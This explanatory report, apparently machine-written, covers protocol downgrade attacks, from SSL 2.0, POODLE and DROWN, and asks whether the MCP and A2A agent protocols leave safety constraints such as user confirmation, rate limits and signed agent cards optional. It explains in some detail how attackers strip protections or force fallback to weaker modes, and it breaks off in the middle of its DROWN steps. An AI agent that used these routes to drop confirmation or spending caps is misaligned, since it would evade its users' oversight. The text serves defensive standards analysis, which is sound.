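# Protocol downgrade attacks and optional safety features in AI agent standards

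## What a downgrade attack is and how protections become optional

In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes with the messages between two computers so that they communicate in a less secure mode than the best one they both support. For example, they might use weak encryption, or none, when both could use strong encryption. The attack works only if the weaker mode is still available, which it usually is because designers keep old modes so that new products work with old ones. Security researchers have described such attacks since the 1990s, mostly in the protocols that protect web traffic and email. The problem has come up again with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, because the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other make many protections optional.

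### Protocols, handshakes and attackers

A protocol specifies which messages parties can exchange, in what order, and what each party does when it receives one. Much of what researchers know about downgrade attacks comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that web browsers use for encrypted connections, and its predecessor, Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). In TLS, a client (such as a browser) opens a connection to a server (such as a bank's website), and the two begin with a handshake. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current text of the standard, defines the handshake as the initial negotiation that sets the terms for everything they exchange afterwards.

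During the handshake, the client and server must agree on a protocol version and on algorithms. In TLS up to version 1.2, a cipher suite is a named set of algorithms, including one for agreeing on a key and one for encrypting with it. The client sends a list of the suites it supports, and the server picks one. The server also sends a certificate, in which an organisation the browser already trusts vouches that a public key belongs to the site. Usually, the server then signs part of the handshake with the matching private key, and the client checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who has copied the certificate but lacks the private key cannot produce that signature.

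Designers assume that an attacker controls the network between client and server. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) assumes an attacker who can read, change, drop and insert messages, and who has enough computing power to break weak cryptography. Someone who runs a wireless hotspot or controls a router along the way has roughly this access to the traffic. Rescorla likewise requires the TLS connection to stay secure when the attacker has complete control of the network.

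### A worked example

For example, a client and a server might both support a strong mode S and a weak mode W. The client offers every mode it supports and accepts any of them in reply. The server chooses the strongest offered mode that it also supports. If no one tampers with the messages, the client offers {S, W} and the server picks S.

Now suppose that nothing protects the offer in transit and an attacker deletes S from it. The server receives {W}, so it picks W as the strongest mode in common and replies with W. The client confirms that W was in its offer and goes ahead. Both programs have followed their rules. Neither can detect the attack from the messages it receives, because an honest exchange with an old product that supports only W would look the same. As long as the rules allow connections with old products, they also allow this attack.

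Alashwali and Rasmussen recount that SSL 2.0 had this flaw, which let an attacker cut the list of cipher suites down to the weakest. The designers of SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the handshake. Each party uses the newly agreed key to compute a short code over all the handshake messages, as it sent or received them. In the example, the client's code would cover {S, W} and the server's only {W}, so the codes don't match and the parties end the handshake. This kind of check is called transcript binding.

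The check fails if W is so weak that the attacker can work out the key before the handshake ends, because the attacker can then forge the code as well. Alashwali and Rasmussen base their own illustration on a case of this kind, the Logjam attack of 2015. In Logjam, the server must support the weak mode, but the client need not. This is because in TLS 1.2 and earlier the server's signature does not cover the choice of cipher suite, so the attacker can rewrite that choice on its way back to the client. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the entire handshake.

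### Losing a protection without an attack

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which has no encryption of its own, but two servers can upgrade their connection to TLS with a command called STARTTLS. An attacker who corrupts or removes that command interferes with the negotiation and keeps the mail in plain text. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a measurement study that found corrupted STARTTLS commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. Two parties can also end up unprotected when nobody has tampered with their messages.

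Many mail servers, however, continue in plain text whenever the upgrade to TLS fails, whether because of an attack or an incompatible setting. They are designed to fall back this way so that mail still gets delivered. Some administrators never turn TLS on, so their servers never try to upgrade.

Strictly speaking, only interference is a downgrade attack, but an attacker can also cause a fallback, so the two can overlap. Some browsers used to retry a failed handshake with an older version of the protocol, and the POODLE attack of 2014 exploited this by making the handshake fail. The causes still need different fixes. Transcript binding exposes an altered offer, but it does nothing about a retry, because both parties have the same record of the weaker offer in the second handshake. It also does not help when nobody has switched a feature on, which only a requirement or a different default can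 fix.

### A taxonomy of downgrade attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen sorted fifteen published attacks, on TLS and on protocols that use it, by four properties.

| Property | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Element | what the attacker downgrades | an algorithm; the protocol version; the whole TLS layer |
| Vulnerability | the flaw that lets the attack through | implementation (faulty code); design (a flaw in the specification); trust model (a flaw in who relies on whom, such as servers that share one key) |
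| Method | what the attacker does to the messages | modifies, drops or injects them |
| Damage | what the parties lose | broken security (a guarantee such as secrecy fails); weakened security (a less preferred mode that nobody has yet broken) |

The attack in the S and W example downgrades an algorithm by modification, exploiting a design flaw. Design flaws matter most to anyone writing a standard, because even a perfect implementation retains them. Alashwali and Rasmussen classify the mail servers' weakness as a design flaw too. SMTP does not require TLS, so administrators whose servers let mail go out in plain text kept to the rules, and on this reading the fault lies in the rules. The classification is not obvious, since one could instead blame the administrators.

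In thirteen of the fifteen cases, the damage was broken security. That count may be too high, because nine of the attacks had not been implemented, and Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly assumed the worst case for those. They also always treat the attacker as an outsider on the network, so their taxonomy wasn't designed for the dishonest counterparts an AI agent may have to deal with.

### Required, recommended, optional

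Whether a weak mode remains available depends largely on whether the standard uses MUST, SHOULD or MAY. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these words for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes TLS and many other internet standards. The designers of agent protocols use the same words. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks behaviour that is truly optional.

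Under Bradner's definition of MAY, a product that has an optional feature must be prepared to work with a product that lacks it, except for what the feature itself provides. This matters little if the feature is a convenience. If the feature is a signature, however, a plain reading requires the product to keep working with a counterpart that signs nothing, unless another rule lets it refuse. Bradner also asked authors to use words such as MUST sparingly, where interoperation requires them or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. People who want stricter agent protocols can cite the reference to harm, while those who want looser ones can cite the word "sparingly".

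A standard can use the word MUST for a protection and still let users turn it off. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) distinguishes features that are mandatory to implement from those that are mandatory to use. Every conforming product must contain a mandatory-to-implement feature, though the user may disable it. If a feature is mandatory to use, the parties must not communicate without it. Schiller reports that the IETF's consensus was to make security mandatory to implement, but not mandatory to use. Some networks are closed to outsiders and security processing can slow them down, so it is reasonable to let whoever deploys the product, which may be a whole company, disable the feature. Products must still include it in case it is needed later, because protocols meant for protected networks tend to end up on the open internet,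 and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add security.

Schiller also warned against treating security as a single requirement. When a building's heating vents take commands over a network, the commands don't need to be secret, but it matters who sent them and whether anyone changed them on the way.

A developer must also decide what the product does when a protection is missing or a check fails. Refusing to continue is called failing closed, and continuing anyway is called failing open. A TLS server that finds no acceptable algorithms in common with the client must break off the handshake, so it fails closed. The mail server that sends its messages in plain text after a failed upgrade fails open. The retrying browsers did some of both, because each handshake failed closed but the browser then started a weaker one.

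### MCP and A2A

An agent protocol is a shared format that AI agents use to reach tools, services or other agents. The most widely used is probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it so that developers would not have to write a separate connector for every data source. A company puts its data or tools behind an MCP server, and an AI application connects to it as a client. In 2025 the maintainers announced on the MCP blog that Anthropic was donating MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

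Anthropic's software kits for building with MCP were downloaded more than 700 million times a month as of November 2026, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to the company's figures in Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but actual use also grew. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

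The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent delegate work to another agent, quite possibly one that belongs to another company, whereas MCP lets an agent use a tool. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Salesforce and others as founding organisations. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. More than 150 organisations support A2A, though this is better evidence of interest than of traffic. An agent advertises itself through an agent card, a document that states its identity, skills, address and login methods.

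The client receives the other agent's card and progress reports on its task, but cannot see that agent's tools, memory or plans. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of version 1.0, concludes that the client therefore cannot verify what the other agent does with the data it receives. Developers often use the two protocols together, with an A2A agent calling MCP servers. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), which compares MCP, A2A and two smaller protocols, lists downgrade as a risk of such combinations because the protocols have different rules for whom to trust and how to check identity.

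### Security features and safety constraints

The protections in the TLS example, such as the server's signature and encryption, are all security features, meaning they protect identity, secrecy or integrity. Agents also need safety constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do or checks before it acts.

User confirmation is the standard example of a safety constraint. In the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase described tools that would check with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. Another constraint is a rate limit, which caps how many tool calls an agent may make in a given time. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a checkpoint between agents and their tools, provides for both approval and rate limits, and requires every component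 to fail closed.

Any client can check whether a signature matches the messages, but it is harder to verify that a person approved a request. A message field with the value "approved" shows only that some program filled it in. A signature on the field would show which program did so, but not that a person read the request. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lists principles of user consent but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". (It uses the word "security", although much of the list concerns what this report calls safety.) There may also be no user to ask. In a November 2026 draft for file transfers on the Model Context Protocol blog, the application obtains the user's approval before it sends a file, and if no user is present, a policy decides.

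The history of TLS applies to safety constraints only by analogy. The known attacks removed encryption or weakened its keys. Losing a spending cap is similar in that a protection both parties could have used is gone, but it is unclear whether the same remedies would work.

### The question and four positions

Should the protocols for AI agents make safety constraints mandatory, or leave them for the parties to negotiate? There are four main positions:

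1. Require protections and remove the weaker modes, because an attacker or a careless administrator can reach any weak mode that the protocol still permits.
2. Leave protections optional, so that developers can support "exactly the features they need", as the maintainers put it in the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification.
3. Keep the choice but secure the negotiation, so that nobody on the network can alter an offer without the parties finding out.
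4. Enforce safety outside the protocol, in an application or gateway that can refuse an action whatever the messages contain.

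## What MCP and A2A require and what they leave optional

Neither MCP nor A2A fits entirely within one of the four positions. MCP lets server operators decide whether to restrict access, but those who use its authorization scheme must follow many strict rules. MCP recommends but does not require that users confirm an agent's actions. A2A lets each agent set its own terms in its agent card, including features that all its clients must support.

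MCP names its revisions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28, according to the Model Context Protocol website. The current version of A2A is 1.0. For each protection, it matters how strongly the specification calls for it and what a party should do when the other party lacks it. Several of the rules concern access tokens, which are strings of characters that a client presents to a server to prove that it has permission.

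| Protocol | Protection | Requirement | If the other party lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Authorization (control over who may use a server) | OPTIONAL; over HTTP, those who support it SHOULD follow MCP's scheme | A server that requires authorization refuses a client without a valid token; no rule for a client whose server does not use it |
| MCP | Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Client MUST | The client names it even if the service that issues tokens does not support this |
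| MCP | Checking that a token is meant for this server | Server MUST | The server rejects the token |
| MCP | PKCE, which protects login codes against theft | Client MUST | The client refuses to proceed |
| MCP | Token issuer's identifier in its reply | Issuer SHOULD include it; client MUST check it if present | The client rejects the reply if the issuer had advertised the feature, and otherwise proceeds |
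| MCP | User confirmation of tool calls | SHOULD | No consequence stated |
| MCP | Rate limits on tool calls | Server MUST | No consequence stated |
| MCP | Annotations (a server's own description of how a tool behaves) | Optional; client MUST distrust them unless it trusts the server | No consequence stated |
| MCP | Protocol version in every request | Client MUST | A server that does not support the version returns an error listing those it does |
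| MCP | Any extension | Optional | The party that has it MUST go back to the core protocol or reject the request |
| A2A | Signature on the agent card | Agent MAY sign; client SHOULD verify | The duty to verify applies only if there is a signature |
| A2A | Login | The card declares the methods | The agent MUST reject missing or invalid credentials |
| A2A | Protocol version in every request | Client MUST | The agent MUST treat an empty version as 0.3, and return an error if it does not support the version |
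| A2A | Extension that the card marks as required | The agent decides | The agent MUST return an error |

### Authorization in MCP

The *Authorization* page in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization OPTIONAL. Clients and servers that support authorization and communicate over HTTP SHOULD follow MCP's scheme. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client, a method called stdio, SHOULD NOT follow the scheme and instead take their credentials from settings on that computer.

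The scheme builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft internet standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over a password. In MCP it works like this:

1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses, and the client then looks up which authorization server (the service that issues tokens) the MCP server relies on.
2. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user approves the access.
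3. The authorization server sends a code back to the client through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

Most of the important checks in this process are MUSTs. The client must use the resource parameter to name the MCP server it wants to access, both when it requests the code and when it requests the token. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it and reject it if not. It also must not pass the client's token on to other services. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) page for the previous revision explains that if a server accepted tokens meant for other services, attackers could reuse a legitimate token where it wasn't supposed to work.

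MCP's token checks depend partly on the authorization server. The client must always send the resource parameter, which names the MCP server the token is for, but the authorization server will tie the token to that MCP server only if it supports the parameter. If a token does not name the MCP server, the MCP server must still verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient, or reject the token.

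Someone who intercepts the code in step 3 could try to exchange it for a token. To prevent this, MCP clients MUST use Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The client generates a secret at the start, sends the authorization server a value computed from it, and reveals the secret only when it exchanges the code. An intercepted code can't be exchanged without the secret. The client also has to check beforehand that the authorization server advertises support for PKCE. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the client MUST refuse to proceed if the relevant field is missing, which is probably the clearest fail-closed rule in MCP.

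The rule on issuers is more lenient. A client may use several authorization servers, one of which could be dishonest, so it needs to know which of them sent a given reply. Authorization servers SHOULD include their identifier in the reply, and clients MUST compare it with the one they recorded before they sent the user to the server. If the identifier is missing, the client rejects the reply only if that server had advertised that it would include one. The check therefore fails open for servers that haven't adopted the feature, although the maintainers expect a later revision to turn the SHOULD into a MUST.

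### How the authorization rules changed

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol, 2024-11-05, had no authorization scheme. Its *Overview* (2024) says that the maintainers were considering ways to introduce one, and that clients and servers MAY negotiate their own methods.

The Model Context Protocol added its OAuth scheme in revision 2025-03-26. The authorization page from that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already has the same structure as the current one. Authorization is OPTIONAL, but anyone who implements it MUST implement OAuth 2.1, and every client has to use PKCE.

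Revision 2025-06-18 treated the MCP server and the authorization server as separate roles, even if one company runs both. It also introduced the resource parameter and rules requiring a server to accept only tokens meant for it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to the list of changes, the maintainers wanted to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

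Before revision 2025-11-25, clients had to use PKCE, but the authorization pages did not tell them what to do if the authorization server lacked it. A MUST on one party is of limited use until the standard also covers what happens when the other party can't comply. The maintainers added this in revision 2025-11-25, two revisions after the original requirement, by requiring clients to check for PKCE support and refuse to continue without it.

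Revision 2026-07-28 added the issuer check. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of the changes, the maintainers also clarified that a client must not use credentials with any authorization server except the one that issued them.

The maintainers weakened at least one recommendation, which covers how a client gets the identifier it needs to use an authorization server. In March 2025 they recommended (SHOULD) Dynamic Client Registration, which gets one automatically. They argued that clients can't know every server in advance and that registering by hand would put users off. In November 2025 they reduced this method to a MAY and recommended a replacement, in which the client's identifier is a web address that hosts a description of the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page for July 2026 deprecates the old method, which means the maintainers plan to remove it.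 For now it remains available for authorization servers that don't support the replacement, just as old modes stay in TLS because some products still need them.

Authorization as a whole has been OPTIONAL in all four revisions since March 2025. The maintainers have made the scheme stricter for those who use it, but have not required anyone to use it.

New rules also take time to reach products. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one, so many products at the time were following a revision that did not require clients to refuse to proceed when PKCE was missing.

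### Does MCP mandate OAuth 2.1?

Summaries can lose these distinctions. *What Changed in MCP Spec 2025-03-26?*, by FlipFactory, a company that runs MCP servers, reports that the March 2025 revision "mandates OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for remote servers". That requirement applied only to implementations of MCP authorization, which was optional. A remote server that lets anyone in without a token conformed to the authorization rules then and still does. The current revision places the OAuth 2.1 requirement on authorization servers. An HTTP server that controls access SHOULD follow MCP's scheme, but an operator with a valid reason could use a different one.

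In Schiller's terms, MCP authorization is neither mandatory to implement nor mandatory to use. This is less strict than the IETF practice Schiller described. An MCP product may leave out authorization, so an operator who later moves a server to the open internet may have no authorization feature to turn on.

MCP has binding security requirements beyond the checks in its authorization scheme. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page states that every server that offers tools, whether or not it uses authorization, MUST validate tool inputs, limit how often clients can call the tools, clean up the outputs and "implement proper access controls".

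The last requirement seems to conflict with optional authorization, because a server can hardly control who may do what without knowing who is asking. The two could be consistent if the meaning of "proper" depends on the server. A public weather service might need no access controls, while a server that holds company records would need strict ones, through MCP's scheme or another. But the page doesn't define "proper", so operators have to judge for themselves.

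### User confirmation and tool annotations

MCP tools are designed to be "model-controlled", so the language model can find and call them on its own, but the specification recommends that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. Applications SHOULD show users which tools the model can reach, indicate when it calls one, and ask for confirmation. They also SHOULD show what the model is about to send, so that users can catch private data before it leaves. However, the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

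The documents are inconsistent about how strong this protection is. The overview in the Model Context Protocol draft for the July 2026 revision contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where a host is the AI application that contains the client. The "must" is in lower case, and the same document gives such words their binding meaning only in capitals. The sentence has been there since the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024). The capitalised rule on the tools page is a SHOULD, which covers operations in general in one place and only "sensitive operations" in another, a term the page does not define.

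Because MCP's rule about asking a person before running tools is only a SHOULD, an application that doesn't ask can still conform if its developers had good reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. A server receives the same tool call whether or not a person approved it.

Servers can request confirmation themselves. Instead of completing a call, a server MAY reply that it needs more input and include a question for the user. The client then resends the call with the answer attached. A server could use this for checks like the ones Supabase described. The call does not go through until an answer arrives, so the server doesn't have to rely on the client to decide when to ask, though it still relies on the client to put the question to a person.

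Rate limits are also a safety constraint, but servers MUST apply them. The security considerations on the tools page use MUST for every server duty and SHOULD for every client duty, including user confirmation. The maintainers don't explain the difference there. The page sets no maximum number of calls, so the rate-limit requirement is weaker than it might seem. A tool's definition also has no dedicated field for declaring a limit, so clients have no standard way to check that a server has one.

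Tool annotations could help an application decide when to ask the user. The maintainers introduced them in March 2025 so that servers could describe how their tools behave (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server might label a tool as read-only, for example, or as destructive, meaning it can delete or overwrite data. By March 2026, community members had filed five proposals for new annotations (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, 2026).

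Annotations are optional, and clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a client should not skip a confirmation prompt just because an unknown server has labelled its tool read-only. The application has to decide which servers to trust, since the tools page gives no test for this. Annotations therefore work best where trust is already established, such as when one company runs both the application and the servers.

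### A version in every request

Up to revision 2025-11-25, MCP clients and servers agreed on a protocol version in an opening handshake. Revision 2026-07-28 removed the handshake. Each request now includes its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gives practical reasons for the change. Any of an operator's machines can now answer any request, whereas before, an operator with several machines had to keep sending each client to the same machine or share a record of the session among them.

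If a server does not support the version in a request, it MUST return an error that lists the versions it does support. The client SHOULD then retry with a version they both support, or tell the user that there is none. A client can also ask for the list in advance, and every server has to be able to provide it.

Older products still expect the handshake. The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* page calls them "legacy", products built for the July 2026 revision or later "modern", and products that support both "dual-era". A client and server cannot work together if one is legacy and the other is modern, but a dual-era product works with either. Dual-era support is optional, so each developer decides whether to keep the older modes available.

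A dual-era client first tries the modern protocol to find out what kind of server it has reached. If the server returns an error that only a modern server would send, such as the one for unsupported versions, the client retries with a modern version that both support. If it gets a different error, the client treats the server as old and falls back to the handshake. It does the same if a server on the user's own computer does not reply in time. Over HTTP, the client may fall back further, to a transport that MCP's maintainers first deprecated in March 2025.

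Once the client identifies a server as modern or legacy, it SHOULD remember the result and MAY keep it after a restart. The client tests again if the result turns out to be wrong.

A client and a legacy server follow whichever older revision they agree on. Authorization rules differ greatly between revisions, so the amount of protection lost depends on which one they use. The November 2025 revision includes nearly all of the current checks, but the November 2024 revision has no authorization scheme.

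### Extensions in MCP

Some features of MCP are extensions, which a client and server use only if both support them. One extension, MCP Apps, lets a server show the user interactive elements such as forms and charts. Each party lists the extensions it supports. If only one supports a given extension, that party MUST either fall back to core protocol behaviour or reject the request with an error. Whoever writes an extension SHOULD document which of these to expect.

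This rule is more flexible than Bradner's definition of MAY because it expressly allows a refusal. The choice hardly matters for MCP Apps, since a user who doesn't get a chart can probably make do with text, but it matters a great deal for a protection. If someone wrote an extension for spending caps, a client that conformed to MCP could either fail closed, by rejecting requests when the server lacked the extension, or fail open, by going back to the core protocol and continuing without the cap.

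Some proposals would add protections to MCP as extensions, which is the easiest way to add anything to the protocol because existing products don't have to change. The maintainers have added further authorization mechanisms this way, all of which are optional and leave the core protocol unchanged. An extension's fallback rule, which determines what happens when one side doesn't support the extension, matters as much as the protection itself, but the core specification only recommends that the extension's author write one down.

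### Agent cards and login in A2A

An A2A client fetches another agent's card before it has any reason to trust that agent. The card is the client's only source for the agent's address, login methods and extensions, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2. Anyone who could change the card in transit could therefore send the client to a different host or remove a login requirement.

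To guard against this, an agent's operator can sign the card. The Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists signed cards among the security improvements in A2A's first year. Two copies of a card can have the same content but differ in spacing or field order, which would invalidate the signature, so the operator converts the card to a standard form before signing it. The client does the same conversion and checks the signature with the signer's public key. According to an explainer on the Agentic AI Foundation website, A2A's software kits already include the functions for this, and the Python kit reports an error if the check fails.

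Under A2A, an agent may sign its card and a client should verify any signature, but neither step is required, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7. In AG2's framework, developers have to turn on signing and verifying separately. A signature therefore protects the client only if the developers at both ends have chosen to use it.

Even then, according to the guide, the client's operator needs a policy on whose signatures to accept, where to get the keys, which algorithms to allow and how to handle revoked keys. The recommendation to verify does not cover unsigned cards, so the operator needs a policy for those as well. A client that requires signatures will reject some honest agents. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent behaves as the card describes.

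The card also declares how clients log in. MCP sets out one scheme in detail, whereas A2A lets each agent choose its methods. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* reference describes one such method, the API key, which is a secret string that the client includes with its requests. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that agents MUST reject requests with missing or invalid credentials and SHOULD specify which method they expect. The first rule presumably applies only to agents whose cards ask for a login, because it appears in a passage about types of error, though read literally it would require every client to log in everywhere.

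An agent can also keep a second, fuller card for clients that have logged in, perhaps listing skills that are not in the public card. Clients MUST use one of the login methods in the public card to get the fuller one, and SHOULD then replace their copy of the public card with it.

### Versions and required extensions in A2A

A2A has no opening handshake for versions either. Except for those built for version 0.3, clients MUST state their version in the A2A-Version header (a labelled line at the top of a request). An agent MUST therefore treat an empty version as 0.3. If it doesn't support the client's version, it MUST return an error.

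In MCP, by contrast, a server that supports only the modern protocol rejects an HTTP request without the required version header, so an old client fails at once. A2A's rule lets old clients keep working with any agent that still supports 0.3. In both protocols, however, the operator can drop the old versions and turn away the clients that need them.

A2A is more explicit than MCP about extensions. An agent's card can mark an extension as required. With each request, the client lists the extensions it wants to use, and if a required one is missing, the agent MUST return an error rather than fall back to the core protocol. Clients SHOULD check the card before they use any optional feature, and a client that does this will learn which extensions are required before it sends any work.

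A2A thus lets an agent's operator make an optional feature mandatory without changing the protocol. For example, the operator could require an extension for user approval and refuse every client that does not declare support for it. The extension determines what the client must then do, and the error rule covers only whether the client has declared support. The requirement also applies only to that operator's clients. Another agent offering the same service could omit the extension, and clients that found the approval step inconvenient could use that agent instead.

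## The case for mandatory protections: version fallback in SSL and TLS

MCP and A2A let developers and operators drop old versions, but neither protocol requires them to. Supporters of mandatory protections think both should. They argue that an attacker can force a connection into a weak mode even if nobody uses that mode on purpose, so developers should remove it and refuse to communicate with anyone who doesn't support the strong one.

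Qualys' *DROWN Abuses SSL v2 to Attack TLS* (2016) makes this argument bluntly, concluding that all obsolete cryptography must be removed from every system before it causes more trouble. Qualys, a security company that runs a public test of web servers' encryption, recalled that people had for years defended leaving SSL 2.0 switched on because no browser used it. They had defended the weak modes behind the FREAK and Logjam attacks of 2015 the same way, and had been wrong each time.

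The historical evidence for this comes mainly from three failures, which researchers described in 1996, 2014 and 2016.

### SSL 2.0's unprotected list of ciphers

SSL 2.0 let an attacker edit the client's list of cipher suites. According to Wagner and Schneier's *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol* (1996), the attacker could use this to silently push a user in the United States onto a suite with 40-bit keys, short enough for the attacker to try every possible key. Many products included such suites because of US export law.

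SSL 2.0 was the de facto standard for encrypted web traffic, so most people who used encryption on the web were at risk, though only from attackers who could change messages as well as read them. The flaw was noticed soon after Netscape published SSL 2.0 in 1995, and Dan Simon found the same attack independently.

SSL 3.0 ended the attack through transcript binding, without removing the 40-bit suites. The two parties first agree on a long master secret and derive their encryption keys from it. The check uses the master secret itself, so an attacker who works out a 40-bit encryption key still can't forge it. (Logjam got around this by attacking the exchange that produces the master secret.)

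Even so, Wagner and Schneier found two gaps in the new negotiation. First, the check did not cover the short message that tells the other party to switch protection on. If an attacker deleted this message, a carelessly written program might never switch protection on. An early version of Netscape's reference software had this flaw, which a developer later fixed. The attack worked only against suites with weak encryption or none.

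The second gap was that the server's signature, as in Logjam, covered the key-exchange numbers but not the choice of algorithm. An attacker could therefore get the client and the server to apply different algorithms to the same signed numbers, even if neither algorithm was weak. Wagner and Schneier took this as a warning about flexible negotiation in general. In the worst case, a connection is only as secure as the weakest algorithm that both parties support.

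Products that supported SSL 3.0 continued to accept SSL 2.0 for a while, so an attacker could disguise an SSL 3.0 client's first message as an SSL 2.0 one. The cryptographer Paul Kocher designed a defence in which a client that supports SSL 3.0 hides a fixed pattern in data that is normally random. A server that supports SSL 3.0 recognises the pattern and refuses the connection, while an older server ignores it. Wagner and Schneier thought this worked in normal circumstances, but were less sure about servers that let a client resume an SSL 3.0 session under SSL 2.0. They expected the problem to become irrelevant in the long term, once servers stopped accepting SSL 2.0, but millions of servers still accepted it twenty years later.

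### Browser fallback and POODLE

By 2014, the handshake had protected the choice of version for many years, but browser developers had weakened this protection for compatibility.

A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0 should respond to an offer of TLS 1.2 by choosing TLS 1.0. Some servers had bugs that made the handshake fail instead. To reach these servers, browsers retried with successively lower versions, down to SSL 3.0. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls these retries the "downgrade dance". A browser could not tell an attacker's interference from a faulty server or a bad connection, so it retried in every case.

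The retries probably also helped the bugs survive, since the owner of a faulty server would see visitors arriving as usual. Ristic (2016) had tracked such servers since April 2012 in a survey of about 150,000 popular sites, and reported that they were becoming rarer. Most browsers had supported TLS 1.2 since the end of 2013, so owners had a few years to fix the bugs.

Downgrading a connection to SSL 3.0 helped an attacker because of how that version handles padding. SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks of a fixed length and fills the last block with extra bytes. The final byte gives the length of the padding, but the designers didn't specify what the other bytes should be, so the recipient can't check them. The sender also computes the message's authentication code before adding the padding, so the code doesn't cover it. In *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), a post on ImperialViolet, the Google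 engineer Adam Langley traces POODLE and several earlier attacks to the same mistake in SSL, which authenticates data before encrypting it instead of after.

To use the flaw, the attacker needs control of the network and a script running in the victim's browser, perhaps on a web page the victim has open. The script makes the browser send requests to another site, such as a bank, and the browser attaches the victim's login cookie to each one. The attacker arranges each request so that its last block is all padding, then replaces that block with a copy of an earlier one that ends in a byte of the cookie. The server accepts one altered request in 256 on average, because the final byte can decrypt to any of 256 values and only one matches the correct padding length. When the server accepts a request, the attacker can calculate that byte of the cookie. A 16-character cookie would take about 4,096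 requests.

Most web servers and browsers still allowed SSL 3.0 at the time, according to Middlebury's *SSL broken, again, in POODLE attack*, a reprinted news report. One reason was that Internet Explorer 6 needed it. TLS 1.0 had been available as a replacement since 1999, and Möller had written about the problems with this kind of encryption in 2004. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2014), called SSL 3.0 a protocol that "we all should have ditched a long time ago".

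Möller and colleagues found no reasonable workaround within SSL 3.0. The only alternative to block encryption was the RC4 cipher, which leaks information when the same secret is sent over many connections. Disabling SSL 3.0 at either end would stop the attack completely. For operators who could not do this right away, they proposed a signal that lets a server recognise and refuse an unnecessary retry.

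Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 on 18 November and Firefox dropped the protocol on 1 December, both within seven weeks of the POODLE attack's publication, according to ImperialViolet's *The POODLE bites again* (2014).

### DROWN

In the SSL 2.0 and POODLE attacks, the attacker changed what the victims negotiated. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an old version could endanger even people who never negotiated it. An attacker could record TLS 1.2 traffic between a browser and a server, without interfering in their negotiation, and decrypt some of it if another server, possibly a mail server, used the same private key and accepted SSL 2.0. In this basic form, DROWN isn't strictly a downgrade attack, because the victims use the same mode they would have used anyway.

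DROWN targets RSA key exchange, in which the client chooses a secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt such a message by sending the server many altered copies. His attack worked if the server revealed which copies had the right format after decryption. To hide this, TLS developers made servers substitute a random secret whenever the format was wrong and continue the handshake as usual.

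SSL 2.0 servers used the same defence, but the design of SSL 2.0 defeated it:

1. The attacker sends the SSL 2.0 server an altered copy of a recorded message and asks for an export-grade cipher suite, in which only 40 bits of the key are secret.
2. The server replies with a message encrypted under the new key, without waiting for the client to prove that it knows the key.
3. The attacker finds the key by trying all the possibilities, which takes about a trillion attempts.
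4. The attacker sends the same copy again. If its format was right, the server uses the same key as before. If not, the server makes up a different one.

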